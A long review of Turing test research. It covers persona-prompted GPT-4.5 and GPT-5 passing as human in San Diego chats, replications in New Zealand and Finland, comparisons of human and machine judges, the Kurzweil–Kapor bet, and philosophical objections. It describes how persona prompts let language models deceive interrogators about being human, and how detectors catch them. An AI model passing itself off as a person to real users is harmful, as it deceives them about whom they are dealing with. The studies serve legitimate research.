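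### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

Critics had pointed out that five minutes is short. For the replication, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new Prolific workers and tripled the time limit to 15 minutes. Interrogators could not stop early, so every game lasted the full time, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 in the meantime, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

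Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa in 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA in 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models passed by the registered criterion. After Jones and Bergen corrected for multiple comparisons, GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was borderline significant, so the safer conclusion is that interrogators did no better than chance against it.

Jones and Bergen take this as evidence that time pressure did not produce the original result. That seems right for the pass itself, but time pressure may have affected the size of the pass rates, which were all lower than among the Prolific workers in the five-minute games. LLaMa, with the same prompt in both, fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA fell from 27% to 17%. OpenAI's entry fell from 76% to 59%, though the model had also changed. The falls for LLaMa and ELIZA could each be chance, and the participants were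 different. Within the longer games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Still, one would expect all three rates to fall if extra time helps interrogators a little, and in the five-minute games, longer conversations with LLaMa were associated with more accurate verdicts. Jones and Bergen say that tests lasting an hour or more might be harder to pass.

GPT-5's lower score also fits the pattern with ELIZA and GPT-4o. GPT-5 was newer and stronger than GPT-4.5 but beat the human witnesses by a smaller margin. The two tests used different time limits and interrogators, so their pass rates can't show that GPT-5 is the worse imitator, but they are also no evidence that a stronger model automatically gets a higher pass rate.

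### Why the New Zealand interrogators were nearly always right

*The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, reports the most striking contrary result. It first appeared in January, two months before the San Diego preprint. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, whereas in San Diego they were right against GPT-4.5 with the persona only 27% of the time. Chance can't account for the gap, since even the lower end of the 95% interval for the New Zealand interrogators' accuracy is 86%.

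Temtsin and colleagues suspect that the five-minute limit explains the result. Only 4 of their 74 games, including those between a man and a woman, ended within five minutes, and they argue that a short limit reduces the interrogator's sense that there is more to find out. This was plausible when they wrote, but the later 15-minute games are evidence against it as the main explanation. Those games lasted about as long as the average New Zealand game against the machine, and interrogators still could not identify GPT-5 or LLaMa.

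The two groups of interrogators also look fairly similar. Those who faced the machine in New Zealand were mostly students, with an average age of 22 among the players, and Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments. But each New Zealand interrogator sat in a laboratory, practised on a dummy chatbot beforehand and judged a single game, while each San Diego undergraduate judged four games and was a witness in four more, in a random order. The New Zealand interrogators may therefore have taken more care over each verdict.

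The prompts differ more obviously. The New Zealand prompt described a student at the university with a unisex name and left the rest of the personality to the model. It asked for "formal language" in up to two sentences, and then for frequent grammatical errors and missing punctuation. Formal sentences with mistakes are an odd mixture, and people associate formality with AI. The prompt also told the model to pause before answering, but an instruction can't make a language model pause. In San Diego, the software added the delay. If nothing else slowed the replies in New Zealand, their speed may have revealed that they came from a machine.

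GPT-4-Turbo belongs to the same generation as GPT-4o, which San Diego interrogators identified in almost 80% of five-minute games when it had no persona. The two laboratories' results therefore agree more than you would expect from their headlines, since in both, a model of that generation without an effective persona did badly. The extra time, the greater care and the awkward prompt could easily together account for the remaining difference between about 80% and 97%.

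GPT-4 with a persona passed as human 54% of the time in the 2024 test. Since GPT-4 was no newer than GPT-4-Turbo, this suggests that the prompt mattered more than the model, although the 2024 test was an easier, two-party game. Separating the two causes would require repeating the New Zealand games with GPT-4-Turbo using the San Diego persona.

Temtsin and colleagues would not accept such a pass at face value. They noted that the persona in the 2024 test closely resembles Eugene Goostman, and suggested that the prompt's "social engineering" had produced the result. This is a good objection to any claim that the model thinks. As an explanation of their own result, it supports the view that the choice of character matters a great deal. Jones and Bergen say that Restrepo Echavarria's interrogators, like those in New Zealand, identified the machine more than 90% of the time. He also tested a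 model from the GPT-4 generation, and his interrogators' remarks about its superior intellect suggest that its abilities were not well disguised.

### A Finnish test with a prompt the model wrote

*Cultural Competence in Context* reports a three-party test in Finnish, run in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. The two researchers, from the universities of Helsinki and Tampere, expected the machine to fail because models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard.

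To keep their own skill out of the result, the researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model respond credibly, instead of writing a persona themselves. The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35, used to typing fast on a phone, who should aim to seem ordinary and not intelligent or helpful. The character could forget details, dodge questions and be inconsistent, but had to avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added one instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's.

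This is very similar to the character that Jones and Bergen had found by trial and error. It weakens Bergen's suggestion that models don't know what it takes to appear human, at least for a newer model when asked directly. GPT-4.5 had to start playing once it received the goal, while ChatGPT 5.2 could plan the part first, and that step may have improved the result as much as the newer model did. By 2026, ChatGPT 5.2's training text may also have included reports of the San Diego persona.

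Thirty-six people completed the game, each acting as interrogator in one conversation and as the human respondent in another. In each of at least three rounds, the interrogator typed a question, saw both answers side by side, and gave a verdict with a reason. In their final decisions, 17 interrogators were right and 16 were wrong. The other three chose the lowest confidence level, so the researchers counted them as undecided.

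If each undecided verdict counts as half right, the Finnish interrogators' accuracy was 51%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 68%. The interval excludes the 97% accuracy found in New Zealand and, narrowly, the 70% in Turing's forecast. It doesn't exclude 60% or 65%, because 36 games are too few to reveal so slight an ability. The researchers had predicted that Finnish interrogators would do better than Americans, and with so few games the data can't rule out a modest advantage.

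The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but they don't fully answer the complaint about short tests, because interrogators asked only about five questions each on average and spent part of the time answering someone else's. The amount of text they had to go on was closer to that of the five-minute chats in San Diego than that of the 15-minute ones. As the researchers acknowledge, matching the length of the answers may also have helped the machine, because it removed a clue that a real conversation would contain.

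The Finnish interrogators' main mistake was to treat colloquial Finnish as a sign of the human. They gave this as the reason for a verdict in 23 of the 178 rounds of question and answer, and were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In one round, the respondents were asked what advice they would give to their ten-year-old selves. One answered in relaxed spoken Finnish, with a missing comma, that it was best not to worry so much about other people. The other suggested taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator chose the first as the human because of its style.

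Interrogators did slightly better when they looked for signs of a personal history or for known weaknesses of language models. They might have beaten chance if they had ignored style. Style had been the most reliable clue in earlier experiments where people from one social group tried to pass as members of another, because outsiders usually get the slang slightly wrong. ChatGPT 5.2, whose prompt had asked for everyday expressions, evidently avoided this mistake.

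### How far the word "passed" reaches

The claim that GPT-4.5 passed is well supported under the conditions of the test. In five-minute chats, ordinary American interrogators with no training and no reward for being right chose GPT-4.5 playing a character over a real person most of the time. The evidence from 15-minute chats supports a weaker claim, that interrogators did no better than chance against GPT-5 and LLaMa. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts in AI or psychology, and they suggest that practice with feedback, or payment for correct verdicts, might also make interrogators better. The claim does not extend to the models without their character, since both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa clearly failed among undergraduates with the plainer prompt.

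"Passed" also obscures the difference between 50% and 73%. If interrogators could not tell GPT-4.5 from the humans, they would have chosen it about half the time. They chose it 73% of the time, so they were picking up a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.5 was more convincing than the humans but, strictly speaking, still distinguishable from them, since someone who reversed every verdict would have identified the machine 73% of the time.

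Jones and Bergen reply that an interrogator may well find one of two humans more human than the other, so a machine that seems more human than most people has not necessarily failed. They also argue that a machine can't win a three-party test by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. The second argument is less convincing. When both witnesses give acceptable answers to small talk, the interrogator has little except style to judge by, and a persona prompt is largely a set of instructions about style. The model needs real skill to follow those instructions, but they can still be the reason it wins.

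The human witnesses had no such help, since no one had spent months finding out for them which kind of human is most convincing. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, but they did not test this. Such a test would be the nearest modern equivalent of Turing's man pretending to be a woman, and it would provide a human score to compare with GPT-4.5's 73%.

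## Whether a pass reflects the machine or the judge

A machine may pass because its answers vary in the same ways as people's answers do, in which case no judge can do better than guess. It may also pass because the interrogator overlooks or misreads differences in its answers, in which case a better judge could still identify it. The pass rate alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

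If a judge reliably picks out the machine, the text must contain signs of its origin, but a judge's failure doesn't show that there are none, because a better judge might find them. The obvious approach is to give the same text to several kinds of judge. *Beyond pass or fail*, by Qiwei Zhao and colleagues, did this with people, two language models and a simple statistical classifier.

### Judging one pair of answers

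The text came from the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to measure how well someone understands what other people think and intend. Each of its eight short stories involves something like a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and ends with a question about a character. People, GPT-4 and GPT-5 answered the questions in writing. Zhao and colleagues then paired each model's answers with human answers to the same questions, making 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

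The study used only answers that had earned full marks. Otherwise, a wrong answer would have been a strong hint that a human wrote it, since about a quarter of the human answers in the GPT-4 set lost marks, compared with one of GPT-4's 120.

Each of 3,824 people read one story and one pair of answers. Half had to pick the human's answer and half the AI's, and all explained their choice. GPT-4 and GPT-5 then each judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

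The score is sensitivity, written d′, the same measure as the discriminability score in *BEAGLE*. It compares how often a judge says "the first answer" when that is correct with how often the judge says it when it is wrong:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the first rate, $F$ is the second, and $z$ converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A judge who says "first" 71% of the time when it is correct and 29% of the time when it is wrong has a d′ of 1.1. A judge who guesses, or who always says "first", has a d′ of zero. A negative score means the judge tends to choose the wrong answer.

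| Judge | Author of the machine's answers | d′ when picking the human's answer | d′ when picking the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.10 | 1.36 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | −1.11 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.01 | 2.09 |

These scores don't convert exactly into percentages, because each pair received only eight verdicts per question. Roughly, people asked to pick the human's answer were right a little over 70% of the time against GPT-4 and 55% of the time against GPT-5. In a test with a few dozen games, a machine that judges identified 55% of the time would pass. When GPT-5 judged the same pairs, it was right about 85% to 90% of the time, so its own answers contained plenty of signs that a machine wrote them, and people missed most of those signs.

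The wording of the question also mattered. With only two answers, identifying the human's also identifies the AI's, but people judging GPT-5 were much more accurate when asked to pick the AI's answer than when asked to pick the human's. The text was identical, so this difference can only come from the judges. Interrogators in a three-party test have to pick the human, which was the harder question here. Asking them to pick the machine might lower its pass rate, though nobody seems to have tried this in conversation.

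As a judge, GPT-4 tended to pick its own answer whether it was asked for the AI's or the human's, because it treated length as a sign of AI under one instruction and of a human under the other. Its negative score still shows that it detected a difference. The interrogators who chose GPT-4.5 over the human in 73% of games also detected one.

Since each model judged only its own writing, GPT-5 may have recognized its own style. This doesn't affect the main finding, because the signs were in the writing however GPT-5 found them, but it's unclear how well GPT-5 would judge other models' writing.

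### Punctuation, typos and unreliable explanations

The statistical classifier used twelve features of each answer, including length, punctuation, typos and repetition. For each pair of answers, it weighted the differences in these features to predict which answer was the human's. It was 98.3% accurate for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5 (95% interval 87.5% to 97.5%). Zhao and colleagues had chosen the features from the judges' own explanations, so the classifier mostly relied on things that at least some people had noticed.

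GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, repeated themselves more and had fewer typos. GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's but could be recognized by their dense punctuation and lack of typos. People still treated length as a clue. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learned what AI text looks like from older models and had not adjusted to newer ones. Frequent chatbot users relied on punctuation and typos when asked to pick the AI's answer, and they were more accurate than others. They were no more accurate when asked to pick the human's answer.

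Judges could explain their choices only in part. Zhao and colleagues compared the reasons judges gave with the features that predicted their verdicts, on a scale from −1 (the reasons point the opposite way) to 1 (they match). People judging GPT-4's answers scored between 0.62 and 0.64. GPT-5, as a judge, scored 0.30, significantly below people who judged the same pairs. Its reasons usually named features it had used, but got the direction of some of them wrong. For example, its reasons treated greater detail as a sign of AI, although greater detail made it more likely to judge an answer human.

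A machine judge's verdicts can therefore be much more reliable than its reasons. This is a problem for *HAL* (2026), which tries to make language models more human-like. Its method starts with a language model that judges transcripts from the San Diego tests and explains each verdict. The researchers condensed the model's 2,735 reasons into a list of human characteristics. If those reasons are as unreliable as GPT-5's were, some items on the list could be backwards.

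### Machine judges on real conversations

The 92.5% figure doesn't apply to a normal Turing test. Zhao and colleagues used single written answers, so judges couldn't ask follow-up questions, and nobody had told the models to imitate a person. A model trying to pass can remove these signs, as Jones and Bergen's persona prompts did for punctuation and spelling.

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), including Cameron Jones, tested machine judges on models that were trying to pass as human. For each of 557 five-minute games, they gave each judge both transcripts, one from the human witness and one from the machine. Stuart Watt introduced the idea of a machine judge in 1996, when he proposed an inverted Turing test.

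| Judge | All 557 games | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |

The persona misled the language models almost as it had misled people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect when the machines had no persona, but only somewhat better than chance when they did. GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how predictable the wording is to a language model, did best overall with 89.4%, and the persona made little difference to it. So even when GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played the introverted teenager well enough to beat the human witnesses, their messages contained statistical signs of a language model.

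GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games with ELIZA, while both language models identified ELIZA every time. ELIZA's replies come from rules that a person wrote, so their wording doesn't resemble a language model's. GPTZero's accuracy was lower, at 77.4%, when it classified one transcript at a time instead of comparing two witnesses. This fits Jones and Bergen's argument that a three-party test is harder for the machine to pass.

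These scores don't show that the machine judges are more skilled than the interrogators, because the interrogators had to think of questions and follow two chats at once, while the machines read finished transcripts. Hager and colleagues also point out that the best judges are newer than the models they judged and may have seen those models' output in training. Jones and Bergen had released the transcripts, so a newer judge may also have seen some of the games. None of this weakens the evidence that the transcripts contained signs of which participant was the machine.

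Many other machine judges failed. GPT-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, did no better than chance. With speech, people were instead better judges than machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues had 397 people listen to short recorded conversations, and none of the nine speech systems came close to passing. Nine general-purpose AI models could not reliably tell people from machines in the same recordings, so Li and colleagues had to train a special judge.

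### Six tasks in language and vision

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues report the largest comparison of human and machine judges. They collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models. In the three language tasks, people and models captioned a picture, named a word associated with another word, or chatted. In the three vision tasks, they named the main colour in a picture, listed three things in it, or produced a sequence of points to look at (for people, their recorded eye movements).

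In 72,191 tests, 1,916 people and ten machine judges had to say whether an answer came from a human or a machine. Most of the machine judges were simple classifiers that the researchers trained on labelled answers. Each score below is the mean of a judge's accuracy on human answers and accuracy on machine answers, so a judge who guesses gets 50%.

| Task | People | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
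| Image captions | 57% | 78% |
| Word associations | 53% | 94% |
| Conversation | 57% | 66% |
| Main colour | 58% | Lower than people |
| Objects in a picture | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 57% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues released their first version in 2022 and revised it in 2025, and many of the models were old even then. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well current systems imitate people, but the gap between the human judges and the classifier is still informative. The clearest case is BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. When two copies of it talked to each other, people judged them human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for real people talking to each other. But the classifier, which was given only single sentences, detected BlenderBot more easily than any of the other chatbots.

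Much of the classifiers' advantage in this study came from training, so Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?* goes too far in concluding that machines are "far better than we are at spotting each other". When Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as people had seen in a short practice session, people did better than the classifiers on captions and colours and about equally well on conversation. Classifiers also did worse on answers from a model that was missing from their training data. The 94% for word associations may also be inflated, because a classifier was almost perfect when it represented words the same way as the model that produced the associations.

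Practice with feedback helped people slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant. A group of 33 AI experts recognized machine answers more often than other people did, but they were no better at recognizing human ones.

People were far more accurate when they could ask their own questions. In a small live test with GPT-3.5, judges identified the machine in all ten games, including seven in which it posed as a human. Its safety training sometimes led to replies that identified it as an AI, and judges were not always right when tested with a Llama 3 model that had its safeguards switched off. Ten games against an old model are weak evidence, but a judge's skill clearly includes knowing what to ask, which no test on finished transcripts can measure.

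### Reporting the judge's skill with the pass rate

Ordinary people are the right judges of whether a machine can deceive ordinary people. A fraudster doesn't have to fool a detector such as GPTZero, and Turing also wanted an average interrogator. GPT-4.5's pass is therefore evidence that it can deceive people, even though a detector can find signs of machine writing in its messages. The pass doesn't support the claim that the machine's text is equivalent to a person's.

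A pass rate would be easier to interpret if experimenters also reported how good their judges were. Including ELIZA rules out only judges who are hopeless or inattentive. Experimenters would learn more by testing the same judges on a range of machines, some only moderately hard to detect, and reporting the judges' sensitivity (d′) to each. A d′ of 0.27 against GPT-5 is easier to interpret next to the 1.10 that similar people scored against GPT-4.

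Experimenters should also include judges with relevant experience. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) found that frequent users were good at labeling English articles as human or AI-written, while people who rarely or never used language models were poor at it and overconfident. In the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%. Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from chatbot use in their games, so experience may help less in short, casual chats. Experimenters should therefore measure a judge's skill directly instead of inferring it from a questionnaire.

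Machine judges are easy to add because they can read the saved transcripts after the games end. Experimenters should use more than one kind, since GPTZero and Claude Opus 4.6 failed on different machines. They should first check each judge on systems outside its training data.

The reasons behind wrong verdicts can also reveal a difference between the machine and the human. If a clue leads interrogators to the wrong answer much more often than guessing would, it does distinguish the two, but the interrogators are taking it to mean the opposite of what it does. In the Finnish test, *Cultural Competence in Context*, some of the interrogators' strategies misled them. The overall result was close to 50%, which on its own would suggest that there was no difference to detect.

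## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and whether a pass is a milestone

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 at stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002) gives the terms and both men's arguments. The bet was the first that the Long Now Foundation agreed to administer.

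Kurzweil and Kapor's test is far longer than the five-minute games that machines have since passed, and they settled its terms in advance. People tend to raise the standard for intelligence as machines improve. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an article in Scientific American, quotes a friend of the writer who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike. Kapor can't demand a harder test in 2029 just because machines have improved, although he and Kurzweil can agree to change a rule that proves unfair or unworkable.

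### The terms

Kurzweil (2002) gives the full rules in *A wager on the Turing test*. A three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name a representative, and those two choose a third member who holds a middle position. The committee then appoints three judges and three human foils, who compete with the computer. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.

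Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours by instant messaging. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, six of them with the computer. A full session has at least three trials. The candidates don't have to tell the truth, so the computer and the foils may invent life stories.

To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. The ranking requirement prevents the computer from passing merely because the judges are reluctant to call anyone a machine.

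Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many trials in a session the computer has to pass, and the number could decide the bet. Suppose a computer imitates people perfectly, so that each judge can only rank the candidates at random and call the lowest one the machine. Counting all the possible rankings shows that the computer would meet both conditions in 56% of trials. Its chance of passing a session of three trials would be 92% if it needs one success, 59% if it needs two, and 18% if it needs all three. A lenient rule would also help a weaker computer, especially since Kurzweil may call for extra sessions before 2029 if he finds the money for them.

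### Why the short tests did not settle the bet

| Test | Time for questions | Condition for a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Reading, 2014 | 5 minutes | More than 30% of judges take the machine for a human | Eugene Goostman, 33% |
| San Diego, first three-party test | Up to 5 minutes, shared between two witnesses | Pass rate not significantly below 50% | GPT-4.5 with persona, 73% |
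| San Diego, longer replication | 15 minutes, shared between two witnesses | Pass rate not significantly below 50% | GPT-5 with persona, 59% |
| Kurzweil and Kapor's wager | 2 hours with each candidate | Two of three judges convinced, and a high enough median rank | Apparently not yet held |

After Eugene Goostman's result in 2014, The Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil $20,000. Kurzweil, who would have won the bet, was not impressed. He published a transcript in which the questioner asks how many marbles are in three boxes that hold two each. Eugene answers that there are not too many, but it has forgotten the exact number. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed the test.

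GPT-4.5's result is much better evidence than Eugene's, but it doesn't meet the bet's terms either. The San Diego interrogators typically sent a witness about four messages. In the bet's two-hour interviews, a judge can ask for details of a candidate's childhood and return to them an hour later, or teach the candidate a new game and see how it plays. The computer has to keep its invented past consistent throughout. The terms include Kurzweil's admission that having to invent a history makes the computer's task harder than the foils', because most people can't invent a life that stays consistent under questioning.

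The rules are less strict about who judges. Kurzweil's argument assumes a competent judge and Kapor's assumes a determined one, but the committee only has to use its "best judgment" in choosing judges. Since ordinary judges miss signs of a machine that experienced ones notice, the choice of judges could matter as much as the two-hour length of the interviews. A computer may also play a dull or ignorant character, as GPT-4.5 did, although keeping this up for two hours might lower its rank.

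No session under these rules seems to have taken place by October 2026, and neither man seems to have conceded. In May 2026, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, Kurzweil still gave 2029 as the year by which a machine would pass, though he thought the date might be conservative. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on this wager, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and in September 2025 the forecast put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%.

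### Whether a machine can learn a human life by reading

Kapor expected the computer to fail because it lacks a body, senses and feelings, which he regarded as the basis of memory and identity. Without human experiences, he wrote, it could not fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". He also doubted that a computer could learn about such experiences from books, because most knowledge of physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning that people have never written it down and could not fully express it in words. A judge could therefore detect the lack of this knowledge even in a computer that had read a whole library.

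Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain's methods. He estimated its processing capacity by assuming 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 operations per second at each connection:

$$10^{11} \times 10^{3} \times 200 = 2 \times 10^{16} \text{ operations per second}$$

He thought that conventional chips would reach this figure before 2020, and that brain scanning would reveal how the brain works in well under thirty years. Engineers would then recreate the brain's methods in a machine and educate the machine. Once it had basic language skills, it could read all human literature and millions of websites.

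Developers built language models without first working out how the brain operates and then copying it, so Kurzweil was wrong about the step he emphasized most. He was closer to right about reading, since the models learned most of what they know from text.

Machines' success in short tests also weakens Kapor's argument, since questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing the machine in San Diego. People may put more of their tacit knowledge into writing than Kapor supposed, even if no single account of an experience such as grief is complete. But Kapor had a determined judge in mind, and most of the San Diego interrogators made small talk. A skilled judge with two hours might still find the gaps he predicted.

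Such a failure would not show that the computer was unintelligent. If only someone who has lived a human life can answer some questions well, an intelligent alien would also fail them. The test would then measure how human a candidate is, and intelligence only indirectly. According to The Conversation's *AI is closer than ever to passing the Turing test for intelligence*, passing is good evidence that a system is intelligent, but failing is not good evidence that it isn't. Harder questions about human life make this imbalance worse because they cause more machines to fail despite being intelligent.

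Kurzweil makes the much stronger claim that no set of tricks, and no method simpler than those behind human intelligence, could enable a machine to pass a properly designed test.

### Block's machine with stored answers

The philosopher Ned Block published the best-known argument against such claims in 1981. He imagined a machine that passes the test by looking up its replies. Its makers take all possible one-hour conversations between a judge and a machine and store those in which the machine's side reads like an ordinary, sensible person. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as the current one has and prints the next line.

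The machine gives sensible answers throughout but never works out any of them. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defends the view, which Block calls psychologism, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. If he is right, two systems could behave identically in every situation they might face, yet only one of them would be intelligent.

Nobody could build the machine, because the number of conversations grows too fast. Each reply has to fit everything that came before it, so the machine needs a separate entry for every path the conversation might take. If the judge can choose among $k$ messages at each turn, and the machine stores just one reply to each, then after $n$ messages from the judge the number of different conversations is

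$$N = k^n$$

Suppose there are only 1,000 possible messages at each turn, far too few for ordinary English. The table uses the typical message counts from San Diego and assumes that a two-hour interview runs at the same pace as the 15-minute games.

| Test | Messages from the judge | Conversations the machine must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute game | 4 | $10^{12}$ |
| 15-minute game | 11 | $10^{33}$ |
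| Two-hour interview | 88 | $10^{264}$ |

After 27 messages, or less than forty minutes, the machine would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly $10^{80}$). A modern data centre could hold a trillion short replies, so even under these generous assumptions a lookup machine is conceivable only for very short games. A real computer that lasted two hours with a competent judge would need some general way of working out what makes a sensible reply, and that method would have to take up vastly less space than a list of conversations.

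Whether this answers Block depends on what the test is for. In a later chapter, Block describes Turing's test as an influential behaviourist definition of intelligence, one based purely on what a system does. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so an imaginary machine is enough to refute it, however many atoms the machine would need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly discusses Block's machine as an objection to the claim that certain behaviour guarantees a mind. But Turing declined to define thinking, and someone can treat a pass as good evidence without treating it as a guarantee. A bank, for example, accepts a passport as evidence of identity even though a perfect forgery is conceivable, and would worry only if someone could really make one.

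The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks the size of the table doesn't matter. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, he argues that once people accept that an unintelligent system could give the right answers, they can't assume that such a system has to be enormous. He cites language models as proof that it doesn't. His first point is sound, but the second assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is in dispute, so it can't count as independent support.

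In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He compares it to a man reciting love poetry that someone else whispers to him, because the machine gives only the answers its programmers told it to give. This objection applies well to PARRY, whose programmers wrote most of its lines, but less well to a language model, which regularly produces sentences that nobody prepared.

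John Searle, another philosopher, made a related argument in 1980. He imagined himself in a room, answering questions written in Chinese by following English rules for handling the characters. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. A common reply is that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand. The man in the room passes the test, so Searle's argument doesn't predict that Kapor will win. Kurzweil also accepts that the test can't settle whether a machine is conscious, but he expects people to treat a machine that passes as if it were conscious.

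### The dispute over current models

In early 2026, professors Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment for *Nature* that current language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI). Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the San Diego tests. According to a summary by UC San Diego's Erika Johnson, their case uses three levels of evidence. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires performance such as a gold medal at an academic olympiad and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The professors argue that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that demanding the third would be unfair because very few people could meet it.

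Chen and his colleagues argue that the kind of evidence people use to judge one another's understanding should also count for machines. People can't look inside someone's head, so they infer understanding from conversation and from how the person solves problems, and no single test is decisive. Chen and his colleagues also reject Kapor's requirement of a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it.

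The Hawking example doesn't fully answer Kapor. It shows that someone can be highly intelligent with very little ability to move, but Kapor's concern was with human experience, and Hawking had a lifetime of that. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, also objects that Hawking was an embodied person who could act on his own decisions.

Maudlin challenges the comparison between people and machines more directly. He agrees that people infer intelligence from behaviour, but says they should also use everything else they know. A shopper can usually recognize fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough once the shopper learns that many people have been making convincing imitations. There is good reason to think that a person who answers a hard question unaided does it in roughly the way other people do, and less reason to think so of a machine that engineers built very differently.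 Maudlin doesn't consider this a prejudice against machines, and he would be readier to credit an evolved alien with intelligence.

His point is strongest for conversation. Developers train language models on human writing, so the models are likely to sound human whether or not they think like people, and sounding human is therefore weak evidence that they do. The point has less force against the expert level. A correct solution to a new mathematical problem is hard to explain as imitation of mathematicians' writing, because most text in that style would not solve the problem. The professors' case therefore depends mainly on evidence unrelated to passing as human, and it would be nearly as strong if GPT-4.5 had failed in San Diego.

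Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, also published in *Nature*, rejects even the expert evidence. He argues that people attribute intelligence to one another because they have no other explanation for what people do. But engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this known mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any intelligence. To establish AGI, in his view, someone would have to show that the mechanism alone could not explain what the system does.

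No machine could meet that standard, because everything a machine does follows from how it works. The same is presumably true of brains, and a complete account of how neurons produce speech would not prove that people are unintelligent. Saying that a model predicts text also leaves out most of the explanation. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have no detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. Vannacci is right that people should consider how a system was built when drawing conclusions from its answers, but this makes the inference less certain without ruling it out.

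Other critics think people should never have treated the test as a goal to reach. In *The Turing Test is a Thought Experiment*, Goncalves (2022) describes the dilemma that the test is underspecified and poorly designed as a controlled experiment, yet still attracts interest as a test for true AI. He resolves this dilemma by reading the test as a thought experiment, which can clarify an idea without anyone carrying it out. In *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, he jokes that if AI were quantum physics, people would by now have killed several of Schrödinger's cats. Kapor made a similar complaint in 2002, when he asked how a provocative thought experiment had become a challenge that people seriously tried to meet.

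According to Agência FAPESP's *We are already living in one of the futures* (2025), Gonçalves believes that machines have already passed the test, and that researchers therefore need more robust ways to assess AI. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell told Communications of the ACM that people had taken the test "too literally". In the same article, Cameron Jones, who ran the San Diego tests, suggested that the test could show whether a customer service chatbot has the flexible social intelligence to deal with people in a way they find comfortable. He thought it was hard to say whether the test could identify more general intelligence, because nobody understands human intelligence well enough.

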